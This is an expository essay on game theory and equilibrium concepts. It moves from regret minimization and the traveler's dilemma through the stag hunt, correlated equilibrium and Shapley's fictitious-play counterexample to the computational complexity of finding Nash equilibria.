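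One objection is that a traveler who expects the other to claim 97 should claim 96. Halpern and Pass answer that their players do not expect this. Each player's main belief is that the other could do anything. The player considers it far less likely that the other minimizes regret, and uses this possibility only to choose among claims that are equally good under the main belief.

One weakness of the method is that its predictions depend on assumptions about which strategies players can use and expect. In the changed matching pennies game, it predicts top and right, which is close to what people did, but only if players cannot randomise. If they can, it predicts that Column chooses left and right equally often, but 84% of Column players chose right. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it predicts constant defection if players consider every strategy, with or without a known last round. Halpern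 and Pass get cooperation until just before the end of a long game by assuming that each player expects the other to play tit-for-tat up to some round and then defect. They admit that they need a better account of where such starting beliefs come from.

Regret minimization's predictions for the centipede game depend on the payoffs. With the doubling piles that McKelvey and Palfrey used, it predicts that player 1 always passes and player 2 takes at the last move. Only 15% of their four-move games and 8% of their six-move games ended that way.

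In some games the method leads to plainly bad choices. Capraro discusses a traveler's dilemma with an extra move, punish, which pays its user 2 and gives a traveler who made an ordinary claim a large loss. If the loss is 100, a traveler who makes an ordinary claim risks a regret of 102, the difference between losing 100 and getting 2 by punishing as well. Punishing risks a regret of only 99, so both travelers punish and get 2 each. (Capraro's own figure for the loss, 96, is slightly too small to produce this.) This happens because the method counts every possible move equally, even though neither traveler has a reason to expect the other to punish.

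In a counterexample from Halpern and Pass, two players each choose a number from 1 to 20. If both choose k, each gets 2 to the power k. A player who chooses one more than the other loses slightly more than both would have gotten by matching on the lower number. The first round of deletion removes 20, the next removes 19, and so on until only 1 is left. Both players then get 2, although matching on 20 would have given each more than a million.

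### The single prisoner's dilemma as a test

All three theories have trouble with a simpler game. Capraro cites an online prisoner's dilemma, played once, in which mutual cooperation paid 15 cents, mutual defection 5, and defecting against a cooperator 20. In one version 58% of players cooperated, and 65% did in another that presented the same game differently.

Defecting never causes regret in this game, so regret minimization predicts no cooperation. In level-k models, every player above level 0 defects, and level-0 players who choose at random cooperate half the time, so cooperation can't exceed 50%. Quantal response equilibrium has the same limit, because players are always more likely to choose the strategy with the higher payoff. Capraro also thinks it far-fetched to explain cooperation by miscalculation when the payoffs are this easy to compare.

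In *Cooperative Equilibrium*, Rong and Halpern (2018) drop the assumption that players choose best responses. Their main concept requires each player to get at least as much as they could if the other player always chose a best response to them. Mutual cooperation meets this condition in the prisoner's dilemma, and so do claims of 100 each in the traveler's dilemma. Capraro objects that the sharpest version predicts that cooperation is certain, although only some people cooperate. In Capraro's alternative, players forecast what they would earn as a team, allowing for the chance that the other defects. It predicts 50% cooperation in the online game.

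Moro, Auday and Tohmé argue that no existing proposal satisfactorily explains why game theorists reject the equilibrium claim when they play one another, since experts can hardly have overlooked it. Kindness may be part of the answer. Ten of the 45 game theorists who submitted a single number claimed 100, which is never a best response, and selfish players who expect this would sensibly claim slightly less. But Halpern and Pass point out that a theory based on kindness would also have to explain why people become less kind as the penalty grows.

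Becchetti, Basu and Stanca, in *Experiments with the Traveler's Dilemma*, tested this more directly by changing each player's bonus and penalty separately. Claims fell when both players' penalties rose, and the rise in a player's own penalty accounted for the whole effect. This fits better with people protecting their own money than with people no longer caring about the other traveler.

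## The stag hunt: what players must know to reach an equilibrium

Few people play the only equilibrium of the traveler's dilemma. The stag hunt has several equilibria, including one that both players would gladly play, but a player can't work out from the payoffs which equilibrium the other expects.

Two hunters decide separately whether to hunt stag or hare. If both hunt stag, each gets 4. A hunter who hunts stag alone gets nothing, and a hunter who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does.

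| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria, because a hunter who switched alone would get 3 instead of 4 in the first case and 0 instead of 3 in the second. If the other hunts stag with probability p, hunting stag gives 4p on average and hunting hare always gives 3, so stag is the better choice only if p is greater than 3/4. At exactly 3/4 a hunter is indifferent, so there is a third equilibrium in which each hunts stag with probability 3/4. Each then averages 3, and they hunt different animals 3/8 of the time.

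Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, nobody in the stag hunt gains by betraying a partner who cooperates. A hunter chooses hare only out of doubt about what the other will do. Even a hunter who trusts the other's good sense may choose hare, because the other might have the same doubts.

### What follows from rationality alone

Suppose the hunters are strangers whose rationality and payoffs are common knowledge. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently worked out what this implies. A strategy is rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief that gives positive probability only to strategies the other player could justify in the same way, and so on without end.

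Row can justify hunting stag by expecting Column to hunt stag, and can explain Column's choice by supposing that Column expects Row to hunt stag. The same kind of reasoning justifies hunting hare. Both strategies are therefore rationalizable, and so is every combination of them, including the one where Row hunts stag and Column hunts hare. In that case both players reason correctly but are wrong about what the other will do. Brandenburger and Dekel (1987), in *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria*, credit Tan and Werlang, and also Bernheim, with proving that rationalizability is equivalent to common knowledge of rationality, so common knowledge of rationality implies nothing stronger than rationalizability.

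A game can have a single equilibrium and still leave rational players free to do something else. Bernheim uses a game like this one:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 7 | 2, 5 | 7, 0 |
| **Centre** | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | 5, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 7, 0 | 2, 5 | 0, 7 |

Centre with middle is the only equilibrium, even if the players can randomise. But Row can justify playing top by expecting Column to play right. Column would play right if Column expected bottom, Row would play bottom if Row expected left, and Column would play left if Column expected top, which is Row's original choice. If Row plays only top or bottom, Column plays only left or right, and they outguess each other equally often, each averages 3.5, more than the 3 they get in equilibrium.

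Common knowledge of rationality does lead to the equilibrium in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma and the traveler's dilemma, so the argument that a rational player will predict the equilibrium holds in some games but not others.

Hu and Kaneko (2026), in *Epistemological Bases for Nash and Rationalizability Theories of Prediction/Decision-Making in Games*, defend Nash's theory against rationalizability. In their account of Nash's theory, a player's choice must be best against every choice the player predicts the other might make. A rationalizable strategy has to be best against only some of those choices, so a player may settle on one prediction for no reason and suppose that the other does the same. Hu and Kaneko think this fails to treat the other player as an independent decision-maker.

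Hu and Kaneko acknowledge that players who follow Nash's theory get stuck in games like the stag hunt, because the strategies from different equilibria do not combine into an equilibrium. They conclude that players in such games need something beyond payoffs and logic, such as a social norm, and they don't count this as a failure. Their position is reasonable, but it means that two strangers on a stag hunt can't use the theory to decide what to do.

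### Conditions that are enough

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, asked what players must know to reach an equilibrium. They observe that if each player is rational, knows their own payoffs and knows what the others will choose, then the choices form a Nash equilibrium, since each is a best response to the rest. The players need to know very little else. In one example, two players both play the worse of two equilibria. Each is certain of the other's move but thinks there is an even chance that the other is irrational.

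Players usually don't know what the others will choose, so the main theorems are about conjectures. A conjecture is a player's probability distribution over what the others will do. For two players, the theorem has three conditions:

- both players know both payoff functions;
- both know that both are rational;
- each knows the other's conjecture.

The two conjectures then form a Nash equilibrium, possibly in mixed strategies. Mutual knowledge is enough for this, meaning that everyone knows something but need not know that the others know it. Many economists had thought that equilibrium required common knowledge, and Aumann and Brandenburger had both suggested this in earlier writing.

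To see how the theorem works, suppose that Row is sure Column will hunt stag and Column is sure Row will hunt hare. If Row knew Column's conjecture and knew that Column was rational, Row would know that Column would hunt hare, and could no longer expect stag. The only pairs of conjectures consistent with such knowledge are the three equilibria, in which both are sure of stag, both are sure of hare, or each thinks the other will hunt stag with probability 3/4. The general proof uses the same reasoning. If Column thinks Row may take some action, that action must be a best response to Row's conjecture, because Column knows Row's conjecture and payoffs and knows that Row is rational.

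The theorem is about what players believe, so their actions may still fail to match. If each thinks the other will hunt stag with probability 3/4, both are indifferent between stag and hare, and Row may hunt stag while Column hunts hare.

For three or more players the conditions are stronger. The players must have a common prior, which means that their probabilities differ only because their information differs. Everyone must know the payoffs and that everyone is rational, and the conjectures must be common knowledge.

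Aumann and Brandenburger show why with an example. Rowena and Colin play matching pennies, and Matt either takes a sure payoff of 2 or bets that their coins will match, which pays 3 if he is right and nothing otherwise. Matt thinks that each coin is equally likely to show heads or tails, but that the two will match three times out of four. The bet is then worth 2.25 to him, so he takes it. In equilibrium, Rowena and Colin randomise independently, so the bet is worth only 1.5 and Matt should take the 2.

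In this example the players have a common prior, their rationality is common knowledge, and each knows the others' conjectures. They also agree on how likely each individual player is to take each action. The conclusion that Matt must treat the two coins as independent follows only if the conjectures are also common knowledge.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players can reach an equilibrium by accident. But Aumann and Brandenburger show that if any one condition is dropped, the others no longer guarantee an equilibrium.

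Critics take the result to show how much a defender of equilibrium has to assume. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the requirement implausibly strong, because players often do not know how their opponents will play. The theorem also does not explain how they could find out, which is the problem the strangers face in the stag hunt.

Aumann and Brandenburger concede that knowing what others will do is "undoubtedly a strong assumption", but argue that a player may well know what another player thinks. A car buyer, for example, may know the statistics on customers' bargaining that the salesman relies on. The example is fair, but the buyer's knowledge comes from a large population of earlier customers, so the example supports Nash's "mass-action" reading of equilibrium better than it supports a forecast of how two strangers will play once.

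### Risse's critique and some replies

If the hunters could talk first, they would presumably agree to hunt stag. The usual view, which Catonini (2019), in *Self-enforcing Agreements*, describes as well known, is that in games where players move simultaneously, the Nash equilibria are exactly the outcomes that a non-binding agreement can produce. The philosopher Mathias Risse denied this in 2000. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his argument with this game:

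| | Column presses | Column holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Row presses** | 0, 0 | 4, 2 |
| **Row holds back** | 2, 4 | 3, 3 |

Suppose both players agree to hold back. This is not an equilibrium, since either could get 4 by pressing. But each can see that the other is also tempted to press, and that they get nothing if both do. Holding back guarantees at least 2, so each may prefer to keep the agreement. Risse concludes that an agreement can be self-enforcing without being an equilibrium.

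A weak point in the argument is that holding back is better on average only for a player who thinks there is at least a 1/3 chance that the other will press. A player who trusts the other to keep the agreement should therefore break it. Risse could answer that cautious players choose the option with the highest guaranteed payoff, but such players would hold back even without an agreement.

Aumann argued in 1990 that even an agreement to play an equilibrium may carry no information. In a slightly changed stag hunt, a hare hunter does a little better when the other player hunts stag and so doesn't compete for hares. Row then wants Column to hunt stag whatever Row plans to do, and will urge an agreement to hunt stag either way, so Column learns nothing from Row's promise. With the original payoffs, a hare hunter does equally well whatever the other player hunts and has no motive to mislead,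 so a promise should count for more.

Another defence of equilibrium does not require the players to talk. According to the encyclopedia, Jacobsen (1996) supposed that a player imagines being in both positions, chooses rationally in each, and assumes that the other player is similar and would choose the same way. The player's own choice and conjecture about the other's choice then form a Nash equilibrium. In the stag hunt, however, both hunters may follow this method correctly and still fail to coordinate, because one imagines both hunting stag while the other imagines both hunting hare. The philosopher Isaac Levi raised a deeper objection, that the method requires people to predict their own choices while they are still deliberating, which he held to be impossible.

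Risse found that several other arguments either fail or cover very few games, and concluded that Nash equilibrium is no use as rational advice to people who interact once. According to the encyclopedia, there also seems to be no general justification for using it in one-time interactions, except in games that players can solve by repeatedly eliminating dominated strategies.

Some critics of Nash equilibrium want a concept of rationality that lets players improve on inefficient equilibria. In *Rationality in games and institutions*, van Basshuysen (2021) argues that such concepts conflict with the design of institutions, where economists look for rules that people will have an incentive to follow. This gives designers a reason to keep Nash equilibrium, but it doesn't help the hunters reach one.

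### How players might settle on one equilibrium

The economist Thomas Schelling suggested in 1960 that people coordinate by noticing what stands out, which he called a focal point. Two people who need to meet in New York but haven't arranged a place can often do it. In Bernheim's example, natives go to Grand Central Station and tourists go to the Empire State Building. But if a native has to meet a tourist, and each knows the other's habit, no place stands out.

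An option is usually focal because of something the payoff table leaves out, such as its name or the players' shared past, so theorists have also looked for rules that use only the payoffs. Harsanyi and Selten proposed the two best known in a 1988 book. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it is better for every player, as the stag equilibrium is in the stag hunt. Risk dominance compares how much players lose by departing alone from each equilibrium, and favors the one where they lose more. A hunter loses 1 by leaving the stag equilibrium and 3 by leaving the hare equilibrium, so hare is risk dominant. The test for the repeated prisoner's dilemma gives the same result, since a hunter who thinks the other equally likely to hunt stag or hare would get 2 on average from stag and 3 from hare.

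Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority when the two rules conflict. Harsanyi later changed his mind and dropped it.

In a 1993 paper on what they called global games, Carlsson and van Damme argued for risk dominance. Suppose the value of a hare, x, varies from hunt to hunt, and each hunter has a slightly inaccurate estimate of it. If x is above 4, hunting hare is better whatever the other hunter does, and if x is below 0, hunting stag is better. A hunter whose estimate is just under 4 thinks there is about an even chance that the other's estimate is over 4, in which case the other will certainly hunt hare. Hunting stag is then worth at most about 2 on average, so this hunter hunts hare too.

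A hunter with a slightly lower estimate can reason in the same way about that hunter, and so on down to an estimate of 2. Similar reasoning upward from 0 shows that hunters choose stag up to 2. Rational hunters therefore choose hare when x is 3, however small the errors in their estimates are. If it were common knowledge that x was 3, both equilibria would still be possible.

A little ignorance gives a sharper prediction than perfect knowledge, but the prediction depends on the kind of ignorance. Weinstein and Yildiz proved in 2007 that, for any rationalizable strategy, a suitable small change in the players' beliefs makes it the only rationalizable one. A theorist could therefore choose beliefs that would lead the hunters to hunt stag.

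Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil tested payoff dominance in 1990 with a stag hunt for larger groups. Groups of 14 to 16 people played ten rounds, and in each round everyone chose an effort from 1 to 7. Each person then earned 60 cents plus 20 cents for every unit of the group's lowest effort, minus 10 cents for every unit of their own effort. As in Goeree and Holt's effort game, any common effort is an equilibrium, but everyone gets $1.30 at effort 7 and only $0.70 at effort 1.

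Nearly a third of the players started at an effort of 7, and hardly anyone started at 1. But in every group the lowest effort soon fell to 1, and in the last round more than two thirds of the players chose 1. When people played in pairs with the same partner throughout, most pairs reached 7.

A simple calculation explains much of the difference. Raising your effort by one unit gains you 10 cents if everyone else has chosen a higher level and loses you 10 cents otherwise, so it is worthwhile only if the chance that they all have is above one half. With one partner, you need to be more than 50% sure that person has chosen a higher level, but with 14 others who choose independently, you need to be about 95% sure of each.

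Risk dominance also fits the results of Goeree and Holt's two-player version. But neither rule predicts the first round in the large groups, where choices were spread across the whole range. Those players reached an equilibrium by reacting to earlier rounds, and such learning does not always lead to an equilibrium.

### Acting on a shared signal

Players could also coordinate by acting on something they both observe. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) uses as an example the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each either swerves or goes straight.

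| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Row goes straight** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In two equilibria, one driver swerves and the other goes straight. In a third, mixed equilibrium, both drivers randomize. If the other driver swerves with probability p, swerving gives an expected payoff of 2 + 4p and going straight gives 7p, which are equal when p is 2/3. Each driver then averages 14/3, or about 4.67, and they crash one time in nine.

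Suppose a device picks one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with probability 1/3, and privately tells each driver only their own part. A driver told to go straight knows the other will swerve, and gets 7 by obeying and 6 by disobeying. A driver told to swerve thinks the other is equally likely to swerve or go straight, and averages 4 by obeying and 3.5 by disobeying. Both therefore obey, and each averages (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5.

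This is a correlated equilibrium, a pattern of play in which each player does best to follow a private recommendation from a shared source. No lottery over the three Nash equilibria could give both drivers 5. A public coin toss to decide who swerves would give each 4.5. The recommendations have to be private, because if both drivers knew that both had been told to swerve, each would go straight. The device could do better by having both drivers swerve with probability 1/2 and only one swerve with probability 1/4 for each driver. That gives each driver 5.25, the most an even-handed device can achieve, since a driver told to swerve then expects the same payoff from going straight.

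A signal doesn't help in a single prisoner's dilemma, because a player does better by defecting whatever the recommendation is.

Aumann claims that players need no device. In the Bayesian view of probability, a rational person can assign a probability to anything, including what other people will do. Suppose the players have a common prior over complete descriptions of the world, which include every player's action. Suppose also that, whatever the true state of the world, each player maximises their expected payoff given their own information. Then the distribution of their actions is a correlated equilibrium. The proof takes less than a dozen lines, because the state of the world serves as the device and each player's private information serves as the recommendation.

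Aumann calls equilibrium "an unavoidable consequence" of the Bayesian view, but he means correlated equilibrium, not Nash equilibrium. Players in a Nash equilibrium act as if everyone held the same beliefs about what each player will do and these beliefs were common knowledge. In a correlated equilibrium, players' beliefs can differ. For example, if two of your opponents went to the same business school, you may expect them to act alike without knowing what the school teaches.

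Correlated equilibrium still does not guarantee that the hunters catch their stag. A hunter chooses stag only when at least 3/4 sure that the other will too, so each hunter can be at most a third as likely to hunt stag alone as to hunt it with the other. Hunting stag alone can also be at most three times as likely as both hunting hare, because a hunter chooses hare only when at most 3/4 sure that the other will hunt stag. Together these limits mean that the hunters go after different animals at most 3/8 of the time, the same rate as in the mixed equilibrium, whereas rationalizability sets no limit.

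The limit depends on the common prior, which Aumann says is the only part of the model that does not follow from the Bayesian approach. The argument for it is that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. In one of Aumann's examples without a common prior, two rational players each expect to win 3 on average because each is confident of outguessing the other, even though one player's gain is the other's loss.

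Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, finds Aumann's defence of the common prior assumption purely formal and doubts that the assumption has any clear meaning. A prior is what players would believe before they had any information, even about their own choices, and no real player was ever in that position. Frahm (2016), in *Cognizance vs. Ignorance in Aumann's Model of Strategic Conflict*, also denies that correlated equilibrium is unavoidable for Bayesian players.

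Nau and McCardle (1990), in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, reach Aumann's conclusion from a weaker assumption. A standard principle about betting is that a rational person does not accept a set of bets that is certain to lose. Nau and McCardle extend this principle to all the players together, so that an outsider who bets with them should have no way to make a sure profit. The two overconfident players in Aumann's example fail this test, because an outsider could accept each player's bet on their own victory and profit whoever won.

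## Shapley's game: when learning does not lead to equilibrium

Strangers playing a stag hunt can't work out from the payoffs which equilibrium to play, but people who play often might learn one. Many economists therefore defend Nash equilibrium as a description of what people end up playing with practice.

Mailath (1998), in *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?*, finds the usual justifications for equilibrium, including communication before play and focal points, inadequate. He regards learning as the best justification available. Evolutionary game theory and Nash's "mass-action" interpretation both concern a population that plays the same game repeatedly. Behaviour that has earned high payoffs becomes more common, partly because people copy it. The players are naive. They ignore how their own moves affect others' later play, and they overlook that the others are adjusting too.

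Mailath concludes that people in such models eventually play a Nash equilibrium "in a range of settings". Equilibrium is then the steady state of a community whose members move by trial and error towards the strategies with the highest payoffs, and it is a useful forecast only if the community reaches it.

### Fictitious play

An early model of learning in games is fictitious play, which George Brown proposed around 1950. In each round, each player looks at how often the other has chosen each option so far and picks the option that would do best against those frequencies. According to Berger, Robinson proved in 1951 that the frequencies approach equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game, and Miyazawa proved the same in 1961 for two-player games where each player has two options.

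In *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (1964), the mathematician Lloyd Shapley showed that learning can fail to lead to equilibrium when each player has three options. In his example, two players, Row and Column, each choose 1, 2 or 3. Row wins a point if the numbers match. Column wins a point by choosing the number just below Row's, where 3 counts as just below 1. Otherwise neither player wins a point.

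| | Column: 1 | Column: 2 | Column: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row: 1** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Row: 2** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Row: 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

In the only equilibrium, both players choose each number a third of the time, and each wins a third of the rounds.

Suppose both start with 1 and then use fictitious play, keeping their current choice if it ties with another. After round 1, Column switches to 3 to exploit Row's 1. Row goes on choosing 1 until Column has chosen 3 more often than 1, and then switches to 3 to match. This is how the first 118 rounds go:

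| Rounds | Row | Column | Length of run | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Row |
| 2–3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | Column |
| 4–7 | 3 | 3 | 4 | Row |
| 8–14 | 3 | 2 | 7 | Column |
| 15–26 | 2 | 2 | 12 | Row |
| 27–45 | 2 | 1 | 19 | Column |
| 46–74 | 1 | 1 | 29 | Row |
| 75–118 | 1 | 3 | 44 | Column |

The runs lengthen because a player's new choice has to outnumber more and more earlier choices. When the last run in the table begins, Column has chosen 1 in 49 rounds and 3 in only 6. Column has to choose 3 another 44 times before 3 becomes more frequent than 1 and Row responds.

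Shapley proved that this cycling never stops. Eventually, each run lasts about 1.47 times as long as the one before, so each cycle of six runs takes about ten times as long as the previous cycle. The share of rounds in which each player has chosen any given number keeps swinging between about 13% and 59%.

Both players are better off for this. Fictitious play avoids the three combinations in which nobody wins, so one of them wins every round. Each averages half a point over time, compared with a third in equilibrium.

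The result does not depend on the exact payoffs. Shapley proved it for a class of games whose payoffs have a similar order, with any rule for breaking ties, and it also holds if the players move alternately. He thought such a game needs elements of both coordination and competition.

The starting point may matter more. In *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample*, Ganzfried (2022) started the players from random mixed strategies in a representative game of this class. Fictitious play reached the equilibrium in about a third of the runs, but not in the rest.

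People do not behave quite like the model. In the experiments in *A Simple Test of Learning Theory*, fixed pairs repeatedly played one of two three-by-three games. The theory predicted that learning would lead to the equilibrium in one game but not in the other, at least when the payoffs were high enough. In both games, the equilibrium was fairly close to how often people chose each option on average. However, their choices cycled strongly, so it predicted their next choice poorly.

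### Learning without knowing the other player's payoffs

Fictitious play is a crude rule, since its players don't notice that the other has made the same choice 44 times in a row. But a cleverer rule may not help. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) study uncoupled rules, in which a player's adjustments may depend on what everyone is doing and on the player's own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. Most learning is like this, since we usually see what others do more easily than why they do it. Without assuming that the players are trying to do well, Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no smooth, deterministic uncoupled rule leads to equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium.

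One of their proofs uses a game in which three players each show heads or tails. Player 1 gets a payoff of 1 for differing from player 2, player 2 for differing from player 3, and player 3 for differing from player 1. In the only equilibrium, each player shows heads or tails with equal probability.

Suppose players 2 and 3 toss their coins but player 1 shows heads 51% of the time. This is not an equilibrium, but it would be the only equilibrium of a slightly different game in which player 3 gets about 1.04 instead of 1 for winning with heads. A rule that leads to equilibrium in every game must leave player 1 at 51% in that second game. Player 1's payoffs are the same in both games, so if the rule is uncoupled, it must also leave player 1 at 51% in the original game.

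So when the other two players are at 50%, nothing pulls player 1 back to 50%, and the same holds for players 2 and 3. If the equilibrium were stable, a small cloud of starting points around it would shrink as the players adjusted. The rate at which the cloud's volume changes is the sum of the effects that each player's deviation has on that player's own adjustment. All three effects are zero, so the volume does not shrink.

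Uncoupled players know their own payoffs and one another's choices, which is the information that Aumann and Brandenburger's simplest observation requires. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that this information is enough for players to be in equilibrium but not enough for them to reach it.

Uncoupled rules succeed in some games, including two-player zero-sum games and games that players can solve by repeatedly eliminating dominated strategies. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who knows their own payoffs also knows the other player's. These classes help specify Mailath's "range of settings", though whether a game belongs to one can depend on which strategies are available. Lindgren and Verendel proved that a population playing the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma can settle at constant defection if new strategies appear rarely enough and all its members are conditional cooperators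 who differ only in when they stop cooperating. The population cycled only after they added Followers and players who invite cooperation.

Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2006), found uncoupled rules that reach an equilibrium without mixing whenever the game has one, if players experiment at random and remember the last two rounds. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), remembering one round is not enough, and no uncoupled rule with a limited memory makes the players' probabilities converge to an equilibrium in every game. The successful rules look more like searching than learning, because players try actions at random until nobody wants to change, which could take very long in a large game.

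### How hard an equilibrium is to find

Computer scientists have shown that every known general method for finding a Nash equilibrium may take very long, and they have explained why a fast one is unlikely to exist. They usually show that a problem is hard by proving it NP-complete, which means roughly that a fast method for it would also quickly solve a huge family of notoriously hard problems. NP-completeness suits problems that may have no solution, but Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium, so computer scientists needed a different class of problems.

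The class is PPAD, which the computer scientist Christos Papadimitriou introduced in the early 1990s. It is defined by a problem about an enormous set of points joined by arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and one out of it, so the arrows form separate lines and loops. Given the start of one line, which must end somewhere, the task is to find that end or the end of some other line. A short program gives the points before and after any given point, but following the arrows one by one could take more than a lifetime. PPAD contains every problem that can be translated into this one, and a PPAD-complete problem is as hard as any of them.

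In 2006, Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete in games with four or more players, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng soon proved it for two. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) describes finding an equilibrium as about as close to NP-complete as a problem that always has a solution can be. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (Chen, Deng and Teng, 2007) showed that finding a close approximation is no easier.

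This matters for learning because a computer could simulate the learners. If some simple rule led players to an equilibrium in a reasonable number of rounds in every game, simulating it would quickly solve every problem in PPAD, which few computer scientists expect to be possible.

A defender of equilibrium can answer that these results concern the worst cases, since equilibria of two-player games with random payoffs are easy to find. But Chen and colleagues also proved that changing the payoffs of a hard game slightly at random does not generally make it easy, unless randomized algorithms can solve all PPAD problems efficiently. The computational objection matters most for large games. It does not explain why fictitious play fails to converge in Shapley's game, whose equilibrium is easy to compute.

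In *The Myth of the Folk Theorem*, Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2008) proved that finding even an approximate equilibrium of an infinitely repeated game with three players is as hard as finding one for a two-player game played once, although the folk theorem provides many equilibria to find. It follows that no efficient learning rule can be a best response to itself in every repeated game with three or more players. Halpern, Pass and Lior Seeman later replied that an approximate equilibrium becomes easy to find if the players are limited to fast computation and can use encryption to coordinate punishments.

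### Games that defeat every rule of a certain kind

The rules in Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem cannot use the other players' payoffs. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) drops that restriction. It considers any rule that continuously maps the players' current mixed strategies to their next ones, without randomness or memory, even if the rule's designer knows everything about the game. It shows that there is a game in which no such rule brings play to the equilibria from every starting point.

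The game is a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a closed loop with six sides, while the set of all mixed strategies is solid and has no holes. No rule can leave every equilibrium where it is and steadily draw everything else onto the loop, just as a solid disc cannot be shrunk onto its rim without tearing the disc or moving the rim.

Games with a loop of equilibria are rare because the payoffs have to coincide exactly. But Milionis and colleagues showed that every such rule also fails on slightly altered versions of this game, even if the target is only an approximate equilibrium. Their method covers approximate equilibria in which players could still gain up to about 0.09 by switching, with payoffs between 0 and 1.

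Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, admit that the theorem about exact equilibria depends on the unusual game and on a strict idea of convergence. Without these, the trivial rule of picking one equilibrium and moving straight towards it works. But the players would need to know the equilibrium already, and computing even one step is as hard as finding it.

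Biggar and colleagues conjecture that any rule that reaches equilibrium in every game must have steps that are too hard to compute, unless PPAD is easy. They have proved a weaker result. If such a rule had steps that were easy to compute, and an easily computed measure of progress that improved at every step, then PPAD would be no larger than a class of problems thought to be smaller. They also showed that the standard style of proof cannot settle the full conjecture. A practical rule that always works might therefore still exist, but nobody has found one in more than seventy years. The adjustment rule Nash used in his existence proof cycles in some games.

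### What learning does reach

Learning leads to a weaker kind of equilibrium more reliably than to a Nash equilibrium. A player's regret is how much more they would have earned by playing the best single option in every round, against the same moves by the others. Several simple methods guarantee that regret per round shrinks towards zero whatever the other players do.

In Shapley's game, fictitious play happens to have this property too. After 118 rounds, Row has won 46 times and would have won 50 by always choosing 3. Column has won 72 times and would have won 76, also by always choosing 3. Each player's regret is therefore 4. It grows by 1 in each losing run, and because the runs keep getting longer, the regret per round goes to zero.

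If every player's regret per round tends to zero, the overall pattern of play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* (Soleymani and Piliouras, 2026) defines a coarse correlated equilibrium as a pattern of joint play in which nobody would earn more on average by picking one option beforehand and sticking to it. In one such equilibrium of Shapley's game, the six combinations in which somebody wins are equally likely. Each player then wins half the time, but would win only a third of the time by always playing the same number. The players' choices are linked because both respond to the same history, without any signal telling them what to do.

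Play can approach the set without settling on a point in it, and in Shapley's game the pattern keeps moving around inside the set. The set can also include play in which people choose an option that is always worse than another. Suppose two friends each get 1 if they end up in the same café, A or B, and a slow route to A lowers the payoff of whoever takes it by 0.1. Half the time both go to B, and half the time both take the slow route to A. Each averages 0.95, and no fixed choice would average more than 0.5, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium, even though the direct route to A is always better than the slow one. Correlated equilibrium rules this out because it also requires that no player could gain by deviating after receiving a recommendation. Hart and Mas-Colell note that some uncoupled rules reach correlated equilibria.

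Newer learning rules reach coarse correlated equilibria much faster than older ones. With older methods, total regret could grow with the square root of the number of rounds. In 2026 three groups independently found rules that keep it below a fixed limit forever if all the players use them. The simplest, by Soleymani and Piliouras, predicts each round's payoffs from those of the round before. For two players with three options each and payoffs between 0 and 1, its limit is about 420, so regret per round is guaranteed to be below 0.01 after about 42,000 rounds. The players must be able to see what each of their options would have earned.

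### Two-player zero-sum games

The case for Nash equilibrium is strongest in two-player zero-sum games, where arguments from learning, computation and advice all support it. Every such game has a value, v. Row has a strategy that earns at least v on average whatever Column does, and Column has one that keeps Row's average at or below v whatever Row does. The equilibria are the pairs of such strategies, so a player who uses an equilibrium strategy gets this guarantee without having to guess the other player's plan.

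It also doesn't matter if the players have different equilibria in mind. Row's strategy from one equilibrium guarantees Row at least v, and Column's strategy from another keeps Row from getting more than v, so the two strategies together are also an equilibrium. The drivers who meet on an unmarked road, by contrast, need to have the same equilibrium in mind. Computers can find Row's and Column's equilibrium strategies quickly by linear programming, a standard method for optimising under constraints.

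Reducing regret also leads to them. Suppose Row has averaged a payoff of u, with a regret per round of r for Row and c for Column. No fixed option would have earned Row more than u + r against Column's past choices, so Column's average strategy holds Row to at most u + r. By the same reasoning, Row's average strategy guarantees Row at least u − c. If both use their average strategies, neither can gain more than r + c by switching alone, so these strategies approach an equilibrium as regret vanishes.

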